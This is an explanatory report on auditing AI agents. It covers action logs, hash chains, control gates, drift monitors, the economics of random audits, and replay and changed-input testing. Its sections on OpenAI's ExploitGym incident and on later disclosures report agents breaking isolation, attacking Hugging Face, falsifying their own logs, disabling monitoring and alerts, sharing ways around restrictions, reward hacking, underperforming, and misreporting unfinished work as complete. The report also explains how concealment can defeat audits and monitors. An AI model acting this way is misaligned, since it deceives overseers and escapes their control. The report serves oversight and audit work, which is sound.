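The result applies only to the record the auditor has. The manager's e-mail account may show when the approval was sent, and the auditor can then tell whether the agent followed the rule. A line in the agent's chain of thought such as "the manager has approved this" can't replace that evidence, because the line itself needs evidence to support it. If no system saved the time of the approval, nobody can add it afterwards.

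A deployer can avoid much of this problem by listing the fields each rule requires and checking a test entry for them before the agent starts work. In the sample entry above, the deployer would have found no field for recording a call about new bank details.

Some rules are hard to check even with a complete log. For example, reviewers must interpret a message to decide whether it breaks the rule "Do not disclose information that could identify a customer", and two careful reviewers may disagree. Nian and colleagues leave such rules for future research.

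### How good the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results. The first comes from a security scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic faults are unlikely to produce trustworthy audit records.

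That seems plausible, but the count is weak evidence about the logs of a commercial payment agent. A security fault is not the same as a gap in a log, and only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Several of the projects, such as Generative Agents and MLAgentBench, come from academic research.

Aegis is a gate between an agent and its tools. It scans the contents of each tool call and applies the company's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the decision. The control that stops an improper payment therefore also produces evidence for the audit. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is not a good reason to do without such a gate.

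The figures on accuracy are less conclusive. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). A gate that misses 5% of attacks would still have about a one in twelve chance of blocking all 48. The harmless calls were for tasks such as database queries and file reads, so the rate of wrongly stopped payments could be quite different. If it were the same, Aegis would stop about 120 of every 10,000 legitimate payments.

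The third set deals with missing logs. A method called implicit execution tracing slightly changes how agents choose their words, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the word fragments correctly. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time. Even when the method works, it can show which agent wrote a text but not whether a payment complied with policy.

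The same research group developed all three tools, and it has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. It also gives no guidance on how high a company should set the thresholds for the group's measures. *Auditable Agents* is most useful for deciding what a log should contain, but its argument that companies' logs fall short needs independent evidence.

### Five cases in which every control works

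A company can have a complete log and still miss a violation if it checks each action separately. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an August 2026 article by the advisory firm Forrester, sets out five tests for this weakness. In each one, the company's controls work as designed, but the outcome defeats their purpose.

The first case is a split payment. A policy caps each transaction at $1,000, and an agent that has to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000. Each transfer complies with the rule, so a better log alone would not raise an alarm. But if the log links each transfer to its invoice, a check across the sequence can add up the transfers and stop the second one, which would bring the total to $2,000.

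An auditor can catch a payment that the agent spread over several invoices without knowing the agent's reasons. A weekly limit on the total paid to each supplier would catch it, but would also stop some legitimate payments to suppliers with many invoices.

In the second case, an agent is allowed to look up individual customers to provide support. It retrieves 200 records in separate queries and compiles them into a database, which amounts to a bulk export that no single user is allowed to make. Counting queries is not enough to detect this, because an agent that handles 200 support requests would reach the same number. The log also has to show what the agent produced and where it stored it. A check of the whole sequence can then detect the export without knowing the agent's reasons.

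In the third case, five agents for different product lines contact the same customer on one day, although company policy allows only one contact. Each agent stays within its own limit. Catching this requires the agents' logs to use the same customer number and a shared counter to check that number before any message goes out. The agents' reasons would probably not help, because each agent may have no information about the other four.

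The fourth case concerns human approval. An agent asks a procurement manager to approve a vendor and mentions its low cost, fast delivery and existing relationship with the company, but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. A better log can expose the omission if it contains both the documents the agent retrieved and the exact text the manager saw. A program could also reject any request that lacks required information, such as the latest quality audit. Neither method can establish whether the agent hid the omitted facts or considered them irrelevant, so an auditor who needs to know that has to investigate the agent's reasons.

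In the fifth case, a user asks for the cheapest cloud provider that meets the company's requirements. During its research, the agent starts giving more weight to speed of implementation and recommends a provider that costs 40% more. An auditor would see the mismatch in a log containing the request, the prices and the requirements, because "cheapest" is easy to check.

If the user had asked for the "best" provider, the log would be much less useful, because the auditor would need to know the agent's reasons, specifically how it weighed cost against speed. Rerunning the request with different prices could help show this.

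### What each remedy takes away from the agent

An audit after the event may be too late to get the money back. Forrester describes six ways in which vendors try to prevent such outcomes, and each restricts the agent differently:

| Remedy | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed process model | People define the possible steps and approval points in advance | Taking steps outside the model |
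| Planning by the control platform | The platform makes the plan and passes approved steps to the agent | All planning |
| Plan review | The agent plans, and a separate system can block the plan, narrow it or send it to a person | Changing the plan freely once it is approved |
| Limits on credentials and connections | A gateway controls which tools the agent can reach | Some tools, but none of its planning |
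| Permissions tied to identity | Each agent has a lasting identity, a human sponsor and a defined role | Access outside its role |
| Drift detection | A monitor compares the run with expected behaviour and can stop it midway | Departing far from its usual behaviour |

A fixed process model is the simplest way to prevent the split payment. The software ties each payment process to an invoice number and accepts only one process per invoice, so it does not matter how the agent planned to pay. This works well for routine tasks such as paying invoices, where the company knows the steps in advance, but much less well for open-ended research. Forrester has a stronger objection to platforms that take over all the planning, because they remove the ability the company bought the agent for.

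Plan review preserves more of that ability. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a related method in which software draws up a fixed plan from the user's task and the list of available tools before the agent reads any outside material. Ordinary program code then compares each tool call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls the code flags.

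A fraudster's e-mail cannot influence such a plan, because the plan already exists when the agent opens the e-mail. If the invoice agent follows an instruction in the e-mail to change a supplier's bank details, the code flags the call because it is not in the plan. But if the fraudster has already persuaded an employee to change the details, the €9,800 payment fits the plan, and only a separate check on the new account would stop it.

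Plan review also works less well when an agent has good reasons to change its plan as it learns more, and it is impossible with a purchased agent that hides its plan.

Limits on credentials and permissions would probably catch none of the five cases, because the agents used only access they were supposed to have. These limits still reduce the damage an agent can cause, so they are a sensible minimum. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that can also apply rules to combinations of tools. A company could use such a rule to let an agent read customer records or send e-mail outside the company, but not do both in the same task. ToolGuardian can examine a tool's behaviour and source code as well as its description, which may omit side effects.

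Researchers have less evidence on checks that cover several steps than on checks of single calls. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents a gate with 170 rules and detectors for seven kinds of multi-step attack. Its test sets cover one action at a time, so they could not measure how much the multi-step detectors contributed. A vendor that claims to catch split payments should therefore be able to demonstrate this on whole sequences of actions.

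Drift detection leaves an agent free to plan and act until its behaviour looks unusual. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research review, covers Agent-Sentry, a system that learns legitimate patterns of action from past runs. On two sets of tests, Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of the injections (attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads) that would otherwise have succeeded. It also stopped 4.9% of legitimate runs, and a company would need enough staff to clear those cases quickly.

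This kind of monitor may also miss misconduct that is part of the agent's normal pattern. If an invoice agent has split large payments since its first week, splitting is part of the baseline. Someone therefore has to check the past runs for misconduct before using them to train the monitor.

Forrester recommends combining credential controls with checks on plans or behaviour, since no vendor covers everything. For an invoice agent, a reasonable combination would be a fixed process for payment and narrow permissions for everything else. The agent could still decide how to match an unclear invoice with an order, where flexibility is useful and a mistake is easier to correct.

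### How many companies keep such records

Surveys suggest that many companies would struggle to produce a good action log. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026*, which carries the branding of the security vendor Netskope, asked 1,253 security professionals whether their organisation could prevent a risky action by an AI system. About 32% could not see agents' actions at all, and 35% would see the action only afterwards, in the logs. Another 24% could prevent some actions, and 9% had controls that could stop actions as the agent attempted them.

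The report's claim that 91% of organisations discover an agent's action only afterwards is misleading. The 91% includes the 24% that can stop some actions in advance and the 32% that may not discover them at all. Some organisations may also have had few agent actions to observe, since 34% used agents only in experiments and 10% prohibited them.

Human approval is also far from universal. In a 2026 ISACA poll, 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions before they take effect, and 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards. Another 11% said people step in only after an alert, and 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions.

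A company cannot deliberately log an agent it does not know about. A Cloud Security Alliance survey from April 2026 found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the company Token Security commissioned the survey, which had 418 responses.

TechIntelPro also reports that 68% of respondents to the same survey were highly confident in their visibility into agents. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least half of the respondents were highly confident and had also discovered unknown agents in the past year. Some may have become confident because they had found those agents, but an auditor should still check a company's list of agents.

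Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found a lower figure for a somewhat different problem. In its survey of 750 enterprise leaders, which the software company AvePoint commissioned, 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. Vendors of AI management products benefit from results that show a need for those products, so these percentages are better treated as rough indications. They also do not measure how many companies record the approvals, tool inputs and versions that an auditor needs.

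An auditor can check whether a company's logs are complete by comparing them with outside records. For example, every payment in the bank statement should match either an employee's action or an entry in an agent's log. If a payment matches neither, an unknown agent may have made it, or a known agent's log may be missing an entry. The auditor should find out which before relying on the rest of the log.

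## Whether the records themselves can be trusted

A payment may be missing from an agent's log because nobody recorded it, or because someone deleted the entry later. If the invoice agent can both pay a supplier and edit the file that lists its payments, it can remove or change the record of any payment it makes. A person with edit access can do the same. The head of accounts payable owns the invoice agent and has to answer for a €14,000 payment that went out without approval. If that manager can add an approval to the log afterwards, the entry is weak evidence that anyone approved the payment before it was made.

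### Four levels of protection

*Auditable Agents* rates the protection of records on a scale from none to digital signatures. The lowest level is an ordinary file or database table, where anyone with write access can change an entry without leaving a trace.

Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones, including deletion. This is enough to stop the agent and most employees from altering the records. Whoever administers the storage may still be able to switch the restriction off or replace the whole file, so the auditor has to find out who has those rights.

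A hash chain makes changes to the records detectable but does not prevent them. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change almost certainly gives a different one. In a chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote the entry. The logging software signs each entry, or the latest hash, with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who changes the entry cannot produce a valid signature for it without the secret key. If the agent can use the secret key, the signature adds no evidence, so the company has to keep that key on a system the agent cannot reach.

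### A hash chain with three entries

Real logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, whose results are usually written as 64 characters. A much weaker calculation is enough to show the principle. Each entry's hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the payment in euros and dividing by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as 0.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation before dividing | Hash (remainder) |
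|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €14,000 | 3 × 0 + 14,000 = 14,000 | 42 |
| 2 | €9,800 | 3 × 42 + 9,800 = 9,926 | 953 |
| 3 | €2,500 | 3 × 953 + 2,500 = 5,359 | 374 |

Suppose someone later changes the first payment to €9,400 to bring it under the €10,000 approval limit. The auditor recalculates the first hash and gets 427, but the log contains 42.

A more careful forger would also replace the 42. The second hash would then no longer fit, so the forger would have to recalculate it and the third. The new chain of 427, 114 and 848 would be consistent, and an auditor who had only the log could not tell that anything had changed. But if the company had sent the last hash to the auditor on the day of the payments, the auditor would have 374 on file and could see that it doesn't match the 848 at the end of the log.

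A single hash stored where the forger can't change it therefore protects every entry before it. Entries written since the last copy was sent aren't protected this way, so a company that sends a hash every hour leaves fewer entries open to forgery than one that sends it every month.

The toy calculation can miss a change. Changing €14,000 to €14,997, for example, would leave all three hashes the same because the remainder does not change. A real hash covers the whole entry, including the time, the account and the approval, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

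### What no chain can detect

A hash chain protects only the records that someone entered into it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which proposes a method for drawing audit samples, includes a table of possible attacks. According to the table, hashes and signatures deal with altered items, but finding items left out of the population requires external evidence.

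Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which an agent working for OpenAI launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI still monitored the original agent, but not the new deployment. Checking a hash chain over the existing records would not have revealed this gap, because nobody had altered those records.

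In another case, the monitor kept recording its findings, but the record was of little use unless someone opened it, because two agents had suppressed the alerts that would have told a person about the findings.

The second gap is that an entry can be false when it is written. The agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) worked on coding tasks and could not tamper with their logs, but 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, and 33% of their solutions disguised a special case as a general rule. A signed log would have preserved these false reports unchanged, and a careless reader might take the signature as evidence that they are true.

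### Separate custody and outside records

The simplest way to protect a log is to have someone else keep it. For the invoice agent, the payment software could send each entry straight to storage run by the company's security department. The finance department and its agent could add entries but not change them, and internal audit would receive the latest hash every day. If a vendor keeps the log, the deployer can ask for the same daily hash, since a vendor may also have reasons to alter the record of a failure.

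Separate custody does not fill in missing entries or correct false ones, so the auditor still has to reconcile the log with outside records. The auditor should look for payments on the bank statement that are missing from the log, and for logged payments with no match on the statement, which may never have taken place. The auditor should get the statement directly from the bank, not through the agent.

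Many of an agent's actions do not appear in bank records. If an agent reads a customer's file, the only record besides the agent's own may be the database's access log, which helps only if the agent cannot edit it. Messages to suppliers are easier to check because the suppliers have copies.

Records kept by outsiders have already exposed what AI agents did. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *rogue model hacks HuggingFace, agents can infer CoT monitoring from blocking feedback*, Hugging Face detected and disclosed the July attack on its systems, and OpenAI then investigated and found its own models were responsible. Import AI (2026) describes an earlier incident in which outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had used an obscure German wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers think OpenAI already knew, but the public learned of it from the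 traces left on the wiki.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack also led to the most thorough published attempt to reconstruct what a group of agents did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report what they found during six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

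The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second, they noted that the data were incomplete. After each report, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

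Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. From the attack alone, one would guess that they wanted to steal the answers, but many already had a way to produce the right flag without solving the task. They believed that the scorer would check their transcripts, detect that they had obtained the flag improperly and disqualify them. They hoped to learn how it worked from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face's systems. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer did not perform this check.

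Expecting a check also gave the agents a reason to tamper with their own records. At least 20% of the agents in the data expressed clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages. That 7% includes only the falsifications the investigators recognised, so the real share could be higher. All the ones they saw were small, and by July 13 the agents had not found a way to change earlier entries.

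Three people could not read all this material. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, for all of them. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". Their classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs.

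GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that did the reading, had also taken part in the attack. "We cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied," the investigators write, as quoted by Platformer. They noticed no specific lie but were not confident that they would have noticed one. As with any monitor, people should check a random sample of such a model's conclusions.

The investigators also note that their data missed a small part of the communication and activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government publication, explains that this kind of reconstruction is hard even when each agent's log is legible, because the planning behind a decision is spread over many agents and hand-offs, and no single log contains all of it.

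### What access to the reasoning added

The messages between agents are records of actions, and they would have revealed much of the plan by themselves. The chains of thought also showed that agents recognised, before they joined the attack, that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their "peers". Without the chains of thought, an investigator could reasonably have suspected that many of the agents had misunderstood their permissions.

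Action logs are usually better evidence than an agent's own account, but here the agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. The investigators could still read about the tampering in the agents' chains of thought. The agents did not seem interested in changing these, although a scorer with full access to the transcripts could have read them too.

Wijk and colleagues report that whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. This finding deserves less weight than the admissions, because agents can leave a motive out of their reasoning.

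An ordinary deployer would have had much less to work with. Many providers would give it only summaries of the reasoning, and it could not see the records of other customers' agents. It would also struggle to pay for the analysis. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and Hall and Thompson report that OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

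Suppose a supplier complains that the invoice agent broke into its system. The deployer could probably establish what happened by comparing its own log with the supplier's records, but it might never learn whether the agent had recognised that it was exceeding its instructions. A contract can help by requiring the provider to preserve the raw reasoning after a serious incident and to let an outside investigator read it.

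### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI had considerable influence over the investigation. It set the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's handling of the affair. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so they paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

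These terms are a good reason to think the inquiry was not independent in the way a financial audit is. The company under examination supplied the evidence, chose the period and had a say in the wording. In their defence, the investigators point out that they took no payment, although they accepted the credits. Their report also states at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

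The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other AI companies from allowing similar investigations. They admit that this worry affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this, because companies could not refuse an audit.

The report's findings are embarrassing enough to OpenAI that the company's influence clearly did not suppress everything unwelcome. They are good evidence of how the agents behaved during those days in July, but they don't show whether OpenAI should have noticed earlier, because that question was outside the report's scope.

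### When random audits make an agent comply

The agents tampered with their records because they expected someone to check them. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the incident mathematically, with each agent deciding whether to attack based on whether it believes that a check exists, whether or not one does. Announcing that cheating would go undetected would therefore have prevented the attack, but no company could adopt that as a policy. In the model, a credible check strengthens the incentive to tamper, so a company that checks the records also has to keep them out of the agents' reach.

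Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, treat the problem more generally. Their economics paper has not been through peer review. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to spend on hiding it. The provider decides how often to audit and how heavy the sanction is. In simplified notation, the agent's expected payoff from a violation is:

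G − c − (a × q × S)

G is the agent's gain from the violation, c is the payoff it gives up to conceal the violation, a is the chance of an audit, q is the chance that an audit finds the violation despite the concealment, and S is the sanction. If compliance has a payoff of zero, the agent complies when every available way of violating the rule has a negative expected payoff.

Take a sanction of 100 (all the numbers here are invented). An open violation costs nothing to conceal, and an audit finds it 90% of the time. Careful concealment costs 4 and cuts that to 20%. Two agents differ only in how much they gain:

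| Chance of an audit | Agent that gains 5 | Agent that gains 10 | Chance of catching the agent that gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | Complies | Violates and hides it | 2% |
| 31% | Complies | Complies | No violation to catch |

At an audit rate of 5%, the agent with more to gain gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 from an open violation and 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 from a hidden one. At 10%, it gets 1 from an open violation and 4 from a hidden one, so it does better by hiding. Doubling the audits has stopped the other agent but cut the chance of catching this one by more than half. An auditor who finds fewer violations after adding audits therefore can't conclude from that alone that conduct has improved.

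To stop the hidden violation, the audit rate has to be at least (G − c) / (q × S), which is 6 / 20, or 30%. With a sanction of 1,000 it would be 3%. A company cannot fine a clerk more than the clerk owns, but a provider writes the objective on which it trains the agent and can make the penalty in that objective as large as it likes. Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

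1. Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
2. The agent cannot find out before it acts whether an audit will take place.
3. The sanction can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

If the agent gives up 4 to conceal the violation and this removes all the evidence, q is zero and the violation still nets the agent 6, regardless of how often the provider audits or how large the sanction is. The provider then has to reduce what the agent gains from the violation or increase what it gives up to conceal it.

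The second condition matters most when audits are rare. Suppose the agent can pay 1 to learn whether a payment will be audited. It then violates the rule only when there is no audit, for an expected gain of 10 × (1 − a) − 1, where a is the audit rate. This gain is positive whenever the audit rate is below 90%, and a heavier sanction does not reduce it because the agent never incurs the sanction.

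An auditor can meet this condition by choosing the sample after the payments have gone out. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* adds the precaution of fixing the list of items with a hash before the random draw, so that nobody can alter the list to suit the sample. The paper calculates that if an audit has a 10% chance of picking the one bad item, a sanction of nine times the gain is enough to deter a cheat who weighs only the expected result. If the cheat can secretly make the draw five times and submit the most favourable result, the sanction has to be 99,999 times the gain.

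Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face attack. The first condition held, because evidence of the main violation survived. But the agents expected nothing worse than disqualification, and an agent with an impossible task had no credit to lose. OpenAI had also set the scorer in advance, so agents could benefit from learning how it worked. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping. For the invoice agent, this would mean treating "I could not confirm the bank details and have asked a manager" as a successful result.

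### Whether agents respond to penalties

Gans and Holden's model is a theoretical prediction and does not prove that deployed agents behave this way, as Market Business News points out in a summary of the paper. Its most doubtful assumption is that an agent treats a sanction as a reason not to act. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) starts from a different premise, that the preferences of AI agents are unknown by-products of training. A provider can write a large penalty into training without knowing whether the trained agent will always avoid the penalised act or only avoid it where it expects a check. Gans and Holden accept that a nominal sanction may not change what an agent prefers, and that the agent may give up nothing by concealment if it uses the provider's resources.

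*Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares incidents involving AI agents with theories of crime, finds no case of classical deterrence in its record, because that requires the offender to anticipate a sanction. The ExploitGym agents did expect disqualification and went to great lengths to avoid it, but their concern was losing the reward for the task at hand, and they responded by trying to hide the violation. That fits what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which offenders change how they offend but do not stop. *Deviant Machines* cites two documented parallels among AI systems.

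People falsify records too. *Audit Evasion* recounts how the Quaker Pet Group, a Walmart supplier, falsified its order forms so that it appeared to buy from a certified factory, instead of switching to a more expensive factory that complied.

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), reviewers gave research agents feedback for up to five rounds, during which the agents' methods of cheating changed. The paper proposes a model in which agents weigh the reward against the risk of getting caught, but does not fit it to the data. The agents may have been doing what the feedback suggested, without weighing any risk.

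The monitoring failures that OpenAI disclosed in October are harder to explain as a calculated choice, because the agents were doing ordinary engineering work and had no obvious gain from switching off a monitor. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to Help Net Security, and is investigating whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. If the models don't understand why it matters, clearer instructions might help more than a heavier penalty.

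*Deviant Machines* warns that punishing an agent in training may teach it to evade detection, unless the provider keeps the signal it uses for punishment separate from the one it uses for monitoring. The warning is credible because models in OpenAI's earlier experiment learned to hide their intentions after OpenAI penalised them for writing them down.

A deployer usually has no say in how the provider trains the model, so it cannot set the sanction. But it can keep the log where the agent cannot change it, and audit a random sample of payments drawn after they have gone out. Such an audit can find improper payments even if it does not deter the agent.

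## Testing an agent without knowing its reasons

An auditor can judge a random sample of finished payments using four kinds of test that need no explanation from the agent. The auditor can check the result independently, repeat the task from stored inputs, change one input to see whether the decision changes, or compare outcomes across groups of customers. A false rationale cannot distort these tests, and they work even if the provider hides all of the model's reasoning.

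### Checking the result

A result check compares the agent's work with an answer from another source. For payments, the auditor can ask a supplier for a statement of account and compare it with what the company paid. If the agent reported no duplicates among 500 invoices, the auditor can use a short program to search for invoices with the same supplier, amount and date.

According to Corporate Board Member, variation in AI outputs is leading auditors to ask whether an output is within an acceptable range, rather than whether a process was followed correctly. For an invoice, usually only one payment is acceptable, the right amount to the right account. The range is much wider for a letter to an unhappy customer, so an auditor can conclude less from checking the result.

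Assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a small experiment on one company's code, illustrates why an agent's own report that its work is complete is a poor substitute for a test. The researchers gave agents a finished refactor (a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged) from which they had removed one check. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the check, regardless of what the agent reported. When the code had only moved, with old and new versions side by side in the log, the agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. On a real rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions and often reported incomplete work as complete.

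An auditor who does not know the right answers can plant errors and see whether the agent finds them. For example, the auditor can add 10 duplicates to a batch of 500 invoices and count how many the agent finds to estimate how well it checks. This also helps with deliberate underperformance, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed in Astra, because a low score reveals poor work whatever the cause. However, an agent that recognises the planted invoices may work harder on them than on the rest.

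A correct result can also come from a forbidden procedure, so the auditor still needs the action log.

### Repeating the task from stored inputs

To repeat a decision, the auditor needs the instructions, the model and prompt versions, the settings, and every tool result the agent received. The test software has to return these stored results instead of calling live tools. If the auditor reruns last month's €9,800 payment against today's database, the invoice appears as already paid and the agent should refuse. If the agent makes a tool call that it did not make originally, there is no stored result, and the auditor has to stop the run or simulate an answer.

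Many tests of agents do not save enough of the run to reconstruct a decision. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) argues that two tests can have the same success rate when only one has saved enough. A deployer should therefore try replaying a few cases before it needs to replay a disputed one.

If the agent pays in 97 of 100 reruns, the original payment was typical of this version. If it pays in only 3, the original payment was either an unusual output or caused by something missing from the record.

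Replay is also useful before a change of model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, delete its last response and have the new model write a replacement. They count each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur, then compare the forecast with what happens after the release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

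For misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of earning reward in training without doing the task properly. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

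Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Such differences matter even more for business agents, which depend heavily on tools. The ChatGPT forecasts excluded enterprise and coding traffic.

An auditor without access to a provider's private logs can use public conversations. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection with five of its models. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on these conversations were weaker than those based on private logs, but still informative.

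A deployer can test an upgrade by running the old and new versions of its agent on the same 1,000 stored cases. Suppose the two versions decide 40 cases differently. Some of these differences are ordinary variation, which the deployer should measure by running the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 25 cases, the upgrade probably accounts for only about 15 of the 40. People can then read all 40 cases instead of all 1,000.

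### Changing one input

To learn what influences a decision, the auditor has to change one of the stored inputs.

Suppose an agent decides whether to approve new suppliers or refer them to a manager. Policy says that personal recommendations must not count. The agent's rationales mention only complete documents and good references, but an auditor suspects that it favours suppliers who name the finance director. The test has three steps:

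1. Make two copies of a stored application that differ in one sentence. One says "Your finance director suggested that we apply." The other says "We read about your company in the trade press."
2. Run each copy 200 times with the same model version, prompt and stored tool results, starting a new session each time.
3. Compare the approval rates.

The neutral sentence is there because the mere presence of an extra sentence might affect the agent. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

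| Copy | Runs | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade press | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Finance director | 200 | 164 | 82% |

The estimated effect is 17 percentage points. Because outputs vary between runs, the auditor also needs a margin of error. With p₁ and p₂ as the two approval rates and n as the number of runs for each copy, the 95% margin is approximately:

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

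The margin here is 8.5 points, so the effect is probably between 8.5 and 25.5 points. With only 10 runs of each copy and approval rates of 80% and 70%, the margin would be about 38 points, and the auditor would learn almost nothing.

The two copies of the input differ only in the changed sentence, so any difference in the agent's behavior too large for chance must come from that sentence. A rationale alone cannot establish this. The hint test of faithfulness is also a changed-input test.

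The test measures a tendency and cannot establish what caused a particular approval. If the recommendation never stops the agent from approving something it would otherwise approve, about 17 of every 82 approvals made with the recommendation would not have happened without it, but the auditor can't tell which 17.

The result also applies to only one application. To reach a conclusion about suppliers in general, the auditor could pick 50 applications at random and run each copy of each application four times. The margin of error should then reflect the variation between the 50 applications, because four runs of the same application do not count as four different suppliers.

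### What a changed-input test can miss

An influence may matter only in combination with another. Suppose the recommendation makes the agent overlook a missing tax certificate:

| Application | Approval rate without recommendation | Approval rate with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98% | 98% |
| Tax certificate missing | 20% | 60% |

An auditor who tests only complete applications finds no effect. Even in a random sample, if 5% of applications lack the certificate, the average effect is only 2 points, although the agent is ignoring the certificate requirement for applications that don't meet it.

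An auditor who removes one factor at a time can also miss factors that matter. If either a low price or a recommendation is enough for approval, removing only one of them from an application that has both changes nothing, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The number of runs needed to test all combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 versions, which take 204,800 runs at 200 runs per version. It is more practical to test only the combinations that would do the most damage.

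The auditor also has to think of the right factor to vary. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. Few auditors would have thought to vary an instruction about Slack when testing whether an agent leaves its monitoring on. An auditor may find such a factor in the agent's chain of thought, if it mentions the instruction.

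### Comparing outcomes across groups of customers

Comparing outcomes can reveal a problem before anyone suspects a particular input. The comparison uses the deployer's own records, so it also works when the vendor keeps a purchased agent's prompts and reasoning secret.

Suppose a refund agent has handled 1,200 requests from customers in each of two regions. It granted 936 in the north (78%) and 840 in the south (70%). The difference of 8 points has a margin of about 3.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor then separates the requests that arrived before the refund deadline from the late ones:

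| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
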